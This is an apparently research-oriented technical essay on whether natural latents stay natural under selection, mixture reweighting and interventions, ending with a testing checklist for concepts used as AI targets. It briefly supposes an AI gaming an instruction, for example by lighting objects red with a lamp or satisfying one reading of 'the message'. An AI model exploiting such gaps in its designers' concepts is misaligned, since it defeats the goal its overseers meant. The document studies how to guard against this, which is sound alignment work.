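Redundancy obeys the same limit however the optimizer selects. Let P be the reference distribution and Q the distribution after k bits of selection, so that no combination of latent and observables is more than 2^k times as likely under Q as under P. The redundancy error under P is the average of log2(1/P(Λ | Xi)), the log loss of the best predictor for P. This loss is never negative. Making some states up to 2^k times as likely can therefore multiply its average by at most 2^k. The best predictor for Q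 does at least as well on Q as the old one, so

H_Q(Λ | Xi) ≤ 2^k · H_P(Λ | Xi)

The error also cannot exceed the entropy of the latent. In the coin example, 4.04 bits of selection could multiply the error of 0.058 bits by up to 16.4, for a limit of 0.96 bits. The actual error was 0.775 bits because only 81% of the original error came from the selected batches. At 9.97 bits of selection, the formula gives a limit of 58 bits, which is useless for a latent with two possible values because its entropy is at most 1 bit.

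If the largest acceptable redundancy error is τ and the measured error is ε, the error is guaranteed to stay within that limit for up to log2(τ/ε) bits of selection. With an error of 0.001 bits and a tolerance of 0.1 bits, that allows 6.6 bits of selection, about the same as choosing the best of 100 samples. Allowing 30 bits with the same tolerance would require an original error below one ten-billionth of a bit. This guarantee covers the worst possible selection, so a latent may well survive much more. It is most useful when the amount of selection is fixed in advance, as in a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one.

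How selection can affect the mediation error depends on whether the optimizer selects on the latent itself or on a readout of it, even if the readout is accurate. For example, an optimizer choosing containers of gas could select on their actual temperature or on the readings from a set of thermometers.

If the optimizer selects on the latent alone, the mediation error grows by a factor of at most 2^k. The error is the information the observables still share given each value of the latent, averaged over those values. Selecting on the latent makes each value at most 2^k times as likely, but does not change the distribution of the observables given that value. If mediation was exact, the observables were independent given every possible value of the latent, and they remain so after any amount of selection.

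The factor of 2^k can occur. Suppose a latent takes some special value once in 1,024 cases, and the observables share 10 bits of information at that value and none at any other. The mediation error is then about 0.01 bits. Selecting for the special value takes 10 bits of optimization and raises the error to 10 bits.

On the other hand, selecting on the latent may leave the error unchanged. If the latent and the observables are jointly normal, the observables share the same amount of information with each other at every value of the latent, so the mediation error stays the same even if an optimizer selects the latent's most extreme values. This requires the variables to remain jointly normal far into the tails, which ordinary data can't confirm.

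Selecting on a readout of the observables can create dependence where there was none, as it did in the earlier example of keeping only pairs of bit strings with an even number of ones. A simpler case is two fair coins flipped independently, for which a constant latent mediates exactly. Keeping only the flips in which the coins match is 1 bit of selection, because half of all flips match. Afterwards, each coin determines the other, so the constant latent's mediation error rises from zero to 1 bit. Since 2^k times zero is zero, mediation error can't have a bound of the form that holds for redundancy. The selection also creates a new exact natural latent, the face that both coins show.

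If mediation was exact under P, the mediation error after k bits of selection is still at most k bits. This follows from the Factorization Transfer lemma, from an appendix by Wentworth and Lorell. If P factorizes exactly and the KL divergence D(Q ‖ P) is at most ε, then Q factorizes to within ε. The proof splits D(Q ‖ P) into the mediation error of Q and a term that measures how far the factors of Q, such as Q(X1 | Λ), have moved from those of P. The second term cannot be negative, so the mediation error is at most D(Q ‖ P). This divergence is at most k bits because it is an average of log2(Q/P), which is at most k in every state.

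The matching coins reach this limit exactly, and so do two random strings of m bits if an optimizer keeps only identical pairs. For many kinds of selection the divergence is smaller than k, which gives a tighter limit. If an optimizer keeps the highest-scoring of 1,024 samples, k can be as large as 10, but the divergence is only about 8.6 bits when there are no ties.

If mediation was only approximate at the start, the existing dependence can grow too. With an initial mediation error of ε, a valid but loose bound is k + 2^k · (ε + 0.85√ε). The square root appears because the quantity averaged in the mediation error, unlike the log loss, is negative in some states. An optimizer can select against those states, removing negative terms that lowered the average. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions with a given KL divergence can differ, bounds the size of those terms.

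Ordinary selection for a high score may create much less dependence than the limit allows. Suppose two independent measurements are normally distributed and an optimizer keeps the pairs with the highest sums. In the selected pairs, the sum is usually just above the cutoff, so a low first measurement implies a high second one. Keeping the top one in 1,024 pairs (10 bits of selection) creates about 1.6 bits of dependence, and keeping the top one in a million (about 20 bits) creates only about 2.0 bits.

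Selecting for a precise combination of the observables can weaken mediation more than selecting for the highest possible value of each. If someone keeps only the runs of the coin experiment with exactly 1,000 heads in total, the number of heads in one batch determines the number in the other. This takes 11 bits of selection, and the batches then share 5.5 bits of information even when the coin's bias is known.

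Only rules that combine the observables damage mediation. A rule preserves exact mediation if it multiplies each state's probability by one factor that depends only on the latent, one that depends only on X1 and one that depends only on X2, because the observables remain independent given the latent. For example, keeping second batches with 470 to 530 heads greatly increases the redundancy error of the median, but the coin's bias still mediates exactly between the two batches. Requiring each of two thermometers to read above 100 °C also preserves mediation, but requiring their average to be above 100 °C does not.

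Selecting on a readout is the same as selecting on the latent if the latent is exactly redundant and the readout gives its value and nothing else. Anything else that affects the readout adds risk. Selecting on a score that depends on the latent and on noise in both X1 and X2 favours particular combinations of noise, which makes the observables dependent. An AI trained to score highly on a detector selects on a readout, so it is not enough to show that a concept stays natural under selection on its true value.

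### Impossible states and the limits of sampling

All of these bounds assume a finite k. If the optimizer brings about a state with probability zero under P, the reference distribution doesn't bound either error. In the example of the two strings of twenty random bits that always agree on their first ten, overwriting those ten bits at random in one string raises the redundancy error of the shared bits from zero to 10 bits. With longer strings, the same action could raise it by any amount.

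Selection within the possible states, by contrast, cannot break exact redundancy. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows this with a graph that has a point for each value of each observable and a line between any two values that can occur together. An exactly redundant latent must have the same value throughout each connected part of the graph. Selection can remove lines but can't add any, so the latent stays constant on each connected part. Bringing about a previously impossible state may add a line between two parts, and the latent can then no longer be read from both observables.

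The post also shows how fragile exact redundancy is. Suppose X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a new random bit replaces the copy. X1 and X2 still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant is exactly redundant, as with the linked coins. The two bits disagree in one case in 200. An optimizer can raise that rate to one in two with about 6.6 bits of selection, after which the two bits share no information.

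A sample of 100 pairs from this distribution has about a 60% chance of containing no disagreements, and so of looking exactly redundant. If N independent samples contain no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After k bits of selection, the rate could still be as high as 3 · 2^k/N. A million samples without a failure would therefore limit the rate to about 0.3% after 10 bits of selection, but would not limit it at all after 19 bits.

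For a latent that can carry a lot of information, such as a million-bit channel, even a sample like this may badly underestimate the average error, because a single unseen failure could be enormous. Sampling from the reference distribution also cannot show whether an unseen state is impossible or only rare.

The alternative to sampling is to derive the conditions from how a model works. If the model is an explicit network of probabilistic dependencies, one can often read off that two variables are independent given a third, or that some combination of values has probability zero. The guarantee then covers rare states too, though only as the model represents them. No comparable method exists for large neural networks. Wentworth has said he expects people to find a candidate signal inside a network by whatever means they can, then check whether it is natural. When a reader asked whether those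 checks would mostly use samples or the model's mechanism, he said this was still a big open question.

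## When a rare case in the model becomes the selected case

A model can assign a tiny probability to a case absent from its training data. If a different concept is natural in that case, this barely affects the naturality error over the whole distribution. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from June 2024, gives an extreme example in which two agents' natural latents differ by a million bits.

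### The million-bit channel

A communication channel takes a random input X1 of one million bits and produces an output X2 of the same length. If the channel works, X2 is an exact copy of X1, so the message is an exact natural latent. If the channel is broken, X2 is a random string independent of X1, so an empty latent, which carries no information, is exactly natural.

Alice is almost sure that the channel works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken. Each gives the alternative a probability of 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. If W is the distribution for a working channel and B the one for a broken channel, their beliefs are

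Alice: (1 − 2^−50) · W + 2^−50 · B

Bob: 2^−50 · W + (1 − 2^−50) · B

Alice puts nearly all of her probability on pairs in which the two strings match. She gives each matching pair a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, and Bob gives it about 2^−50 times as much. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 50, so the KL divergence from her distribution to Bob's is about 50 bits. A typical pair for Bob doesn't match, and Alice gives it 2^−50 times his probability, so the divergence in the other direction is also about 50 bits.

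Alice uses the message, X1, as her latent. It mediates exactly, and the output reveals it unless the channel is broken, in which case a million bits of uncertainty remain. The redundancy error is therefore about 2^−50 × 1,000,000, or 9 × 10^−10 bits. Bob uses the empty latent. It is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is the information that X1 and X2 share under his distribution, which is also about 9 × 10^−10 bits. Both latents are natural to within a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the observables and Bob's contains none.

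Suppose a channel has N bits and an alternative has probability 2^−M. The errors are then about N · 2^−M bits and the divergence is about M bits, but the latents differ by N bits, which can be exponentially larger than the divergence. For example, with M = 100 and N = 2^50, the errors are about 10^−15 bits and the divergence is 100 bits, but the latents differ by about 10^15 bits.

### The same example as selection

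*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is about two agents who disagree, so reading it as a result about optimization is an inference. But the post points out that a 50-bit update can turn one distribution into the other, and the resulting probabilities are the same whether evidence rules out the other states or an optimizer rejects them. The example also grew out of an earlier one about how much optimization a single bit of observation can make possible, according to the authors' reply to a reader.

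Suppose an optimizer starts from Bob's distribution and keeps only the cases in which the output equals the input. Bob gives these cases a total probability of about 2^−50, so this is 50 bits of selection. In the cases it keeps, X1 is random and X2 always equals X1. The mediation error of the empty latent rises from about a billionth of a bit to a million bits.

Weaker selection does far less damage. If the optimizer makes matching pairs 2^k times as likely as Bob believes, the mediation error is about 0.001 bits at k = 20, 1 bit at k = 30 and 1,000 bits at k = 40. Someone who tested the latent under 20 bits of selection would find almost nothing wrong with it.

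An optimizer trying to get messages through the channel would favour exactly these cases. If it could replace a faulty cable, it wouldn't need to search through 10^15 samples.

Alice's latent stops being natural if an optimizer selects in the other direction and keeps only the cases in which the strings differ. The redundancy error of the message then rises from about a billionth of a bit to a million bits, a 2^k-fold increase, which is the general limit. Suppose Alice had told an AI to set the message to a particular text. Her instruction is clear while the channel works. Once the input and output differ, "the message" could refer to either one, and the AI could satisfy one reading while ignoring the other.

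### Why approximate agreement is not enough

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables. Ignoring this assumption and putting the channel's errors into the theorem's bound, ε_med + 2 ε_red, gives a limit of about three billionths of a bit. The true uncertainty is a million bits, because Bob's latent is empty and contains no information about the message.

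The theorem is still correct, but it requires both errors to be averaged over the same distribution. In the channel example, the redundancy error is averaged over Alice's distribution and the mediation error over Bob's. Bob's empty latent has a mediation error of a million bits over Alice's distribution, and Alice's message has a redundancy error of a million bits over Bob's. Using either distribution for both errors therefore gives a limit of at least a million bits, which is correct but too large to be useful.

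Wentworth and Lorell conceded this weakness again in September 2025 in replies to readers of their paper. Two agents that learn from different data will rarely agree exactly, so practical uses of the theorem need a version that tolerates some disagreement.

If two agents agree exactly, they still agree after any selection on the observables, because the selection changes both distributions in the same way. But an optimizer may favour the states they disagree about if they agree only approximately.

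### Proposed repairs

The post suggests requiring agents to use the right natural latent, since several can have similar errors. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to construct one. The method randomly draws a new value for each observable, conditional on the original values of the others, and the set of new values is the latent. This latent is "competitively optimal", meaning that if any latent satisfies the naturality conditions to within some error, the resampled one satisfies them to within a comparable error.

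For Bob, the resampled latent is nearly always random noise, but it has a 2^−50 chance of containing the input and the same chance of containing the output. For Alice, it nearly always contains the message. The information that the two latents carry about the observables still differs by about a million bits, because Alice and Bob disagree about which values the latent is likely to take. They agree much more closely about what each value would imply, so if both learn the latent's value, their predictions about the channel differ by only about 100 bits on average.

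A proof added to the post in July 2024 shows that something similar holds for any two distributions. For n observables, the average divergence between the two agents' predictions, given the value of the resampled latent, is at most n + 1 times the divergence between their original distributions. This is because each resampled variable contributes at most the original divergence, and the observables contribute it once more. The limit for the channel is therefore 150 bits.

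The authors call this bound mediocre and suspect they could improve the factor of n. They suggest avoiding the problem by using only a few observables at a time. If we apply the bound to an optimizer, k bits of selection can change what a value of the resampled latent implies by at most (n + 1) · k bits on average. This limit is useful for a latent that carries a million bits, but not for one that carries five. The resampled latent also contains random noise, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of redundancy in the 2025 paper.

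A simpler latent, which the post does not discuss, works for this example. It is the message if the two strings match, and blank otherwise. It mediates almost perfectly in both cases. Its redundancy error comes only from uncertainty about whether the channel works, since someone who sees one string cannot tell whether the other matches. The table gives the larger of the two naturality errors, in bits, for each latent.

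| Latent | Over Alice's distribution | Over Bob's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| The message (X1) | 9 × 10^−10 | 1,000,000 |
| Empty | 1,000,000 | 9 × 10^−10 |
| The message if the strings match, otherwise blank | 5 × 10^−14 | 5 × 10^−14 |

The last latent is natural for both agents and has a much smaller error than the one either agent was using. It also stays natural under selection for matching or mismatched strings. A reader of the post made the related suggestion that realistic agents would find separate latents for the two cases and assign a probability to each, as people do with two incompatible hypotheses, rather than look for a single latent over the whole mixture. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives a theorem about when a latent over a mixture is also natural over the distributions that make it up.

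However, this latent would be hard to learn. Switching to it from the empty latent would reduce Bob's error by less than a billionth of a bit, which is too little for any ordinary training process to detect. His model would also already need to include a working channel.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealized reasoner that favours hypotheses a short program can express. The observables are now particular strings of data, and the latent is another string. The latent mediates if, together with a separate string of noise for each observable, it is close to the shortest possible description of all the data. It is redundant if, for each observable taken alone, the latent and some noise are close to the shortest description of that observable. If two inductors each find a string that meets both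 conditions over the same data, a short program can convert either string into the other.

The post uses this result to explain how a customer in a foreign bar can point to an unfamiliar drink, say "one of those" and get what they expected. The customer and the bartender have both seen many drinks. If each summarizes the drinks of one kind with a natural latent, their summaries are nearly equivalent, so one example is enough to identify the kind.

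In the channel example, the latent would depend on the strings Alice and Bob actually see. If the strings match, the shortest description contains the message only once, so the message is the latent. If they are unrelated, the latent is empty. The probability each agent assigned to a match beforehand need not matter.

But both inductors must observe the same strings, which the post calls its most egregious simplification. They must also measure program length on the same abstract computer and use only background knowledge that they expect each other to have. The method is a theoretical ideal, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. The latent also summarizes only data that already exist. If optimization produces a new and unusual state, that state adds a new string, and the theorem does not guarantee that the old latent will satisfy the conditions once that string is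 included.

The remaining proposal is to define natural latents over a single true distribution of the environment instead of over each agent's beliefs. Both agents would then look for latents that are, as far as they can tell, natural over that distribution. The 2024 post only sketches this idea and notes that neither agent can observe the whole distribution. The proposal would give Alice and Bob a shared standard, but it would not protect a latent from selection. If the channel really worked once in 10^15 cases, the empty latent would be natural over the true distribution, and 50 bits of selection would still break it.

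Work published in 2026 clarified the problem but did not restore the guarantee. In June, *two classical answers to what do two variables share* described the fragility of exact redundancy under noise as essentially the tiny-mixtures problem. In July, *approximate natural latents have exact prices* noted that its methods for normally distributed observables cannot handle distributions like the channel's, which nearly split into separate blocks of possible states, one for each message, as a perfect copying channel does. Lorell's August 2026 proof covers such distributions, but it compares two latents over one distribution and does not address agents whose distributions differ.

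### Whether the change of concept is a mistake

Several readers of the 2024 post questioned whether natural latents ought to be robust to small updates. One gave the example of two rival theories about how to predict brain activity. A short paper on a clever experiment could settle the matter, and neuroscientists who read it would rightly reorganize their concepts. They might learn the result from the raw data, the full paper or only its abstract, so the number of bits in an update need not be proportional to the size of the system it concerns. Another reader expected abrupt changes, as in phase transitions, but would be more comfortable if the points where they occur were rare.

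This seems right as a point about prediction. If Bob compares the first 100 bits of the input and output and they all match, he should conclude that the channel works and start using the message as a latent. It is less reassuring if someone has used the old concept to define a goal, because even if an AI is right to change its concepts, its designers' instructions may not determine what the goal means under the new ones.

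Readers also disagreed about how often this would happen in practice. One doubted that agents with slightly different training data, or language models and people, would differ in the way that Alice and Bob do. Another replied that agents share only the observables, and the example shows that close agreement about these, as measured by KL divergence, does not determine the latents. The first reader accepted this but said it had not been shown for realistic datasets. That is fair, since a counterexample disproves a general theorem without showing how common such failures are.

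Much of this depends on whether KL divergence is the right measure of agreement. Alice is almost certain that the strings will match and Bob is almost certain that they will not, so it seems odd to call their beliefs close. The post raises this objection but expresses reluctance to give up KL divergence, because it fits well with the rest of information theory and with thermodynamics.

A theorem that instead required the total variation distance between two agents to be small would exclude the original example. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the agents give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is almost 1 for Alice and Bob.

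It would not exclude a modified one. Suppose Alice now gives a working channel a probability of 0.001 and Bob gives it 10^−12. The total variation distance between their distributions is only 0.001, and the KL divergence is below 0.03 bits in both directions. Bob can use the empty latent with an error of a millionth of a bit. Alice can use the latent that contains the message if the strings match, with an error of about 0.011 bits. Her latent carries about 1,000 bits on average over her distribution, while Bob's carries none. All of the difference comes from the one case in a thousand in which Alice expects the channel to work, so a small disagreement can matter if the rare case involves enough information.

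One reader suggested a measure of closeness between distributions that accounts for interventions. People want good concepts partly to control the world, so two distributions might count as close if using them would lead to similar actions. This is attractive for a theory of optimization, but the reader did not give a definition or a theorem.

A stricter measure does preserve the guarantee. Suppose that Bob never gives any combination of observables more than 2^k times the probability that Alice gives it. By the same argument as for selection, the redundancy error of her latent over his distribution is at most 2^k times its original value. The translation theorem, applied over Bob's distribution, then gives

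H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2^(k+1) · ε_red

If both errors are 0.001 bits and the agents' probabilities never differ by more than a factor of two, at most 0.005 bits of uncertainty remain. For the original channel, k is about 50 and the limit is about two million bits. The condition is hard to check because it applies to every state, including those that neither agent has observed. Two agents could make nearly identical predictions about all their data and still differ by a factor of a billion in the probability they assign to a state that an optimizer later produces.

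## Testing a concept across several distributions and under interventions

A rare case barely affects an average, but anyone who knows of it in advance can test a concept on it separately. They can also change how common the case is and see whether the naturality error changes. In August 2024, Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem about such tests in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*.

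### Changing the weights of a mixture

Suppose the reference distribution is a mixture of several distributions over the same observables:

P(X) = α1 · P1(X) + … + αm · Pm(X)

The weights α1, …, αm add up to 1, and the rule that assigns a latent value to each state stays the same when they change. By the theorem, if a latent is approximately natural over the mixture and remains so as the weights vary, then it is also approximately natural over each component.

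Wentworth and Lorell consider two kinds of robustness. In the stronger kind, the naturality error stays below ε for every choice of weights. This makes the theorem trivial, because a component with a weight of 1 is the whole mixture. In the weaker kind, the error is at most ε at one choice of weights, and its gradient with respect to the weights is zero there, so a small change in the weights barely changes the error. From this they conclude that the error over component j is at most ε/αj, where αj is the component's weight.

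For redundancy, the bound holds without any robustness. The redundancy error is an average over states, so it splits into one contribution from each component. Each contribution measures how well a predictor fitted to the whole mixture does on that component, and a predictor fitted to the component alone would do at least as well. Therefore

ε ≥ α1 · ε1 + … + αm · εm

where εj is the redundancy error over component j. None of these terms is negative, so εj ≤ ε/αj. This is the earlier limit on selection in another form. No state is more than 1/αj times as likely in component j as in the mixture, so moving to that component takes at most log2(1/αj) bits of selection.

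A reader of the post gave the example of a dataset of red cars and red apples. If 99% of the photographs show cars, a latent that does little more than summarize the car can be approximately natural. As the share of apples rises, anything specific to cars no longer qualifies, leaving only the redness that cars and apples share.

Suppose the latent records which of two makes a car is, and any large patch of a car photograph reveals the make. The same rule gives an arbitrary answer for a photograph of an apple, and no single patch reveals that answer, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If 1% of the photographs show apples, the redundancy error over the whole dataset is 0.01 bits. Dividing this by the apples' share of the dataset gives a bound of 0.01/0.01 = 1 bit on the error over apples, which is the true error here and the worst possible for a latent with two values. The error over the whole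 dataset would be 0.5 bits, and easy to notice, if there were equal numbers of cars and apples. If a latent's error were still 0.01 bits with equal numbers, its error over apples would be at most 0.02 bits, so it helps to give rare components a high weight in the test.

The example illustrates redundancy better than mediation. Two patches of a car share information about its make as well as its colour, so knowing the colour doesn't make them independent. Redness could be natural if each observable were only the average colour of a patch and the shade varied between objects, so that the latent wasn't constant. The reader also suspected that the example didn't quite match the theorem.

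### The mediation half of the theorem

For mediation, Wentworth and Lorell compare the mixture with the distribution that would result if the latent mediated perfectly. They take the logarithm of the ratio between the two and average it over the states of one component. If the gradient is zero, this average equals ε for every component. They then use Jensen's inequality to replace the logarithm of a mixture with a weighted average of logarithms, and identify the result with the weighted average of the components' mediation errors.

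The last step of the proof is a mistake. Each component's KL divergence averages that component's logarithm over its own states, but this step averages every component's logarithm over the states of just one component.

The conclusion can be false even in a simple case. An equal mixture of two fair coins that always match and two fair coins that always differ has the same distribution as two independent coins, so a constant latent mediates exactly. Changing the weights in either direction makes the coins dependent, so the error is at its minimum at equal weights and its gradient is zero. The theorem's conditions hold with ε = 0, but over each component the constant latent has a mediation error of 1 bit. A small change in the weights would hardly reveal this, since moving from 50% to 55% raises the error to only 0.007 bits.

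The conclusion does hold if the gradient is zero over a range of weights around the one tested. For variables with finitely many values, the mediation error is then the same at all weights, including 1. This condition is close to the stronger kind of robustness, so in practice one has to test mediation over each component directly. Without such a test, exact mediation over the mixture guarantees only that the error over component j is at most log2(1/αj) bits, or 6.6 bits for a component with a weight of 1%.

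Testing the components one at a time is not enough either. Suppose the latent is the result of the first coin, and the coins always match in one component and always differ in the other. The second coin reveals the latent in both cases, so the latent is exactly natural over each component. But over the equal mixture, the second coin carries no information about the first, and the redundancy error is 1 bit. Someone who trained a new predictor for each component would miss this, so the tests should use the same predictor throughout.

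The theorem also covers only the distributions in the mixture. The reader with the cars and apples hoped that their redness would carry over to red ink without further work. It might, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. An AI told to make white objects red might shine a red lamp on one side of them. Only the lit patches would then look red, and testing any mixture of cars and apples would not have revealed this.

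### Invariance across environments

Reweighting changes how often cases occur, but not the process that produces them. To test a concept against changes in that process, researchers can compare data from environments where interventions have altered the process.

Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, assumes that interventions may change anything except how the target variable depends on its direct causes. A relationship that holds in every environment is therefore more likely to be causal. For example, a network that recognizes cows may rely on both their shape and the grass behind them, but only the shape remains a reliable guide when the cow is on a beach.

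Invariant risk minimization (IRM), introduced in 2019, extends the idea to neural networks, which have to learn their own features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe it as a search for a feature map Φ and a classifier β that solve this problem:

minimize (1/E) · [R1(Φ, β) + … + RE(Φ, β)], where β minimizes Re(Φ, β) for every environment e

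Here E is the number of training environments and Re is the average loss in environment e. The condition requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the features. For a natural latent, the counterpart would require one predictor of the latent from an observable to be optimal in every environment.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can satisfy this condition in training and still fail elsewhere. In their model, a label of +1 or −1 shifts the means of two sets of normally distributed features. The shift is the same in every environment for the invariant features but varies for the environmental features. If the observations are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its best solution relies on environmental features.

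Suppose there are two environmental features, and a positive label raises them by 2 and 1 in one environment and by 1 and 2 in another, with the same noise in both. Their sum rises by 3 each time, so a classifier that uses the sum is equally good in both environments and appears to use something invariant. In a third environment, where a positive label lowers the features by 2 and 1, the same classifier gets the labels backwards. Including that environment in training would have ruled the classifier out.

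When the observations are a non-linear function of the features, even many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves everywhere else like a network trained in the ordinary way, without regard to environments. With 100 environmental features, it can match the ideal invariant predictor on all but about 4 in a million training inputs. If there are ten training environments, and the average of a new one is 44 standard deviations from all their class averages, the predictor behaves like the ordinary network on more than 99.9% of the new inputs. For comparison, individual samples typically lie about 10 standard deviations from their own average. If the environmental features are also reversed strongly enough in the new environment, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

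The number of samples needed to tell this predictor apart from the ideal one grows exponentially with the number of environmental features. The theorem shows that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training will find them, although Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the method will often favor them because their training loss is slightly lower. The problem disappears if the training environments cover nearly all the possible ones, but ordinary training should then work about as well.

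Invariance may still help when some data from the new environment are available. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) gives guarantees of fast adaptation for a learner that has labelled examples from the new environment and knows only some of the invariant relationships. This would help someone update a concept after a shift, but not certify it beforehand.

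### Which interventions a description can handle

Research on causal abstraction studies when a simple, high-level causal model agrees with a more detailed one. It makes explicit the set of interventions for which a description is supposed to work. The definition of a natural latent leaves this set out.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses total cholesterol to illustrate why a concept should be tested across several distributions and under interventions. Some experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The paper cites a medical consensus that LDL cholesterol raises the risk and HDL cholesterol lowers it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease.

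They define an exact transformation between a detailed model and a high-level one. Each allowed intervention on the detailed model must have a counterpart in the high-level model. Intervening on the details and then summarizing the outcome must give the same distribution as summarizing first and then applying the counterpart. Total cholesterol fails this test if both diets are allowed, but it might pass if people could change it in only one way.

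*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which 99 people vote on a proposition, and the campaign for it can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the advertisements affect everyone in a group the same way. A high-level model replaces the individual votes with each group's total. This works if the only possible interventions are to run or withhold advertisements. If someone can fix one particular person's vote, that intervention has no obvious counterpart in the high-level model, which can only set a group's total. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes the set of allowed interventions as a way to keep only those that the high-level model can represent.

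Restricting the allowed interventions is reasonable for a political scientist who can only study campaigns. It is risky for a concept that an optimizer will target, because the optimizer may be able to bribe individual voters. Beckers and Halpern also object that exact transformations let a modeller pair interventions in a way that hides important differences. In their stricter definitions, the mapping from detailed to high-level states determines which interventions correspond. One of them, "strong abstraction", considers all potential interventions, not just the allowed ones.

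A latent that is natural under one intervention can stop being natural under another. If people always redden objects by painting them all over, every patch reveals the object's colour. Shining red lamps on the objects has a similar effect on their average colour but breaks redundancy, because a single patch no longer reveals that average. Heating only one half of a divided container of gas breaks the redundancy of temperature in the same way.

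Researchers can test a concept inside a neural network with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, replace some of its internal activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as a high-level model predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this framework as a way to separate faithful accounts of a network from "just-so" stories. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers measure how good an abstraction is by the proportion of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model agree.

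This proportion is another average, so it has the same weakness as a naturality error. If the two disagree in one intervention out of a thousand, an optimizer could find those cases with 10 bits of selection. In addition, the inputs that supply the activations usually come from ordinary data.

Interventions can still go beyond the training data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a study of a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the representation of the board in the model's activations, its predictions changed to fit the new position, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is better evidence that the model uses a concept than a detector's accuracy on ordinary games would be.

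### What robustness implies about an agent's knowledge

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned how the environment works. They represent the environment as a causal network, which specifies each variable's direct causes and its probabilities given those causes. The agent makes a single decision to maximize its utility. Its regret is the difference between its expected utility and the highest expected utility it could have achieved.

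The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it or adding a constant. Suppose the agent knows which change has occurred and has regret of at most δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. Then for almost all decision tasks of this kind, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model includes every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and an optimal agent's decisions determine the model exactly.

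The proof finds where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent gets one point for correctly guessing whether an event will happen. We tell it that we will force the event with probability q and otherwise leave things alone. If an optimal agent switches its guess from no to yes at q = 0.375, the event's total probability there must be one half. Solving 0.375 + 0.625 · p = 0.5 gives the event's natural probability, p = 0.2. To measure the effect of a possible cause, we fix the cause and repeat the procedure. If we allow a regret of 0.1 points, the agent may switch when the total probability is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so p could be anything from 0.12 to 0.28.

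The required robustness is very broad, since it covers local interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model. They also list shifts that are not naturally described as interventions, such as adding new variables or selecting data in a biased way, so testing a concept under interventions doesn't replace testing it under selection.

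Their theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment on which its utility depends. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without this assumption, which covers agents such as factory robots that move objects around. ("Mediation" in the title means that the agent's actions affect its utility through the environment, not that a latent makes observables independent.)

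*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret in every case with a limit on average regret over a family of prediction tasks. In fully observed environments, if average regret is low, we can estimate from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. We cannot infer counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. The accuracy guarantee is also an average, so an average error of 0.01 over 10,000 transition probabilities would allow 100 of them to be completely wrong.

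In the theorems that recover a causal model, the agent is told which task or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) studies agents that have to infer the environment from experience. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and every nearly optimal agent reaches that state. If a wrong action there loses at least 10 points and the agent's total score is within 1 point of the best possible in both environments, the total variation distance between its distributions of memory contents in the two environments must be at least 0.8, ignoring any discounting of later rewards.

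These theorems suggest that a very robust agent would have the information needed to recognize when a concept such as temperature stops applying. They don't show whether the agent stores the concept as a single variable, or what a goal defined by that concept would mean once it no longer applies. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test. For example, an agent that has never needed to tell red paint from red light may treat them as the same thing.

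### A checklist for testing a concept

Before giving an AI a concept as a target, its developers should measure mediation and redundancy under at least these shifts:

- Each known source of data on its own, and mixtures of the sources at several weights, with the same predictor of the latent throughout.
- Environments in which the accidental features of the concept vary independently. The most unusual environments should be kept out of training and used only for testing.
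- Different ways of producing the same value of the latent, such as paint and lamps for redness.
- Interventions on one observable at a time, because these can break the agreement between observables that redundancy requires.
- The cheapest actions by which the AI could change the latent or its readout, even if their results almost never appear in ordinary data.

If the concept passes, the developers can claim that it is natural, to within the measured errors, over the distributions and interventions they tried. They can also claim that k further bits of selection within any of those distributions will multiply the redundancy error by at most 2^k. If the tests covered everything the AI could do, and the sampling missed no rare failures, the concept is safe to use in that respect. Meeting both conditions may be realistic for a thermostat or a simple industrial controller.

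Passing these tests does not show that the concept will survive a new kind of intervention, however many others it has survived. A good average result over many interventions does not rule out a serious failure in one of them. The results also apply only to the abilities the AI had when it was tested, so developers need to repeat the tests whenever the AI gains new tools or learns to act in new ways.

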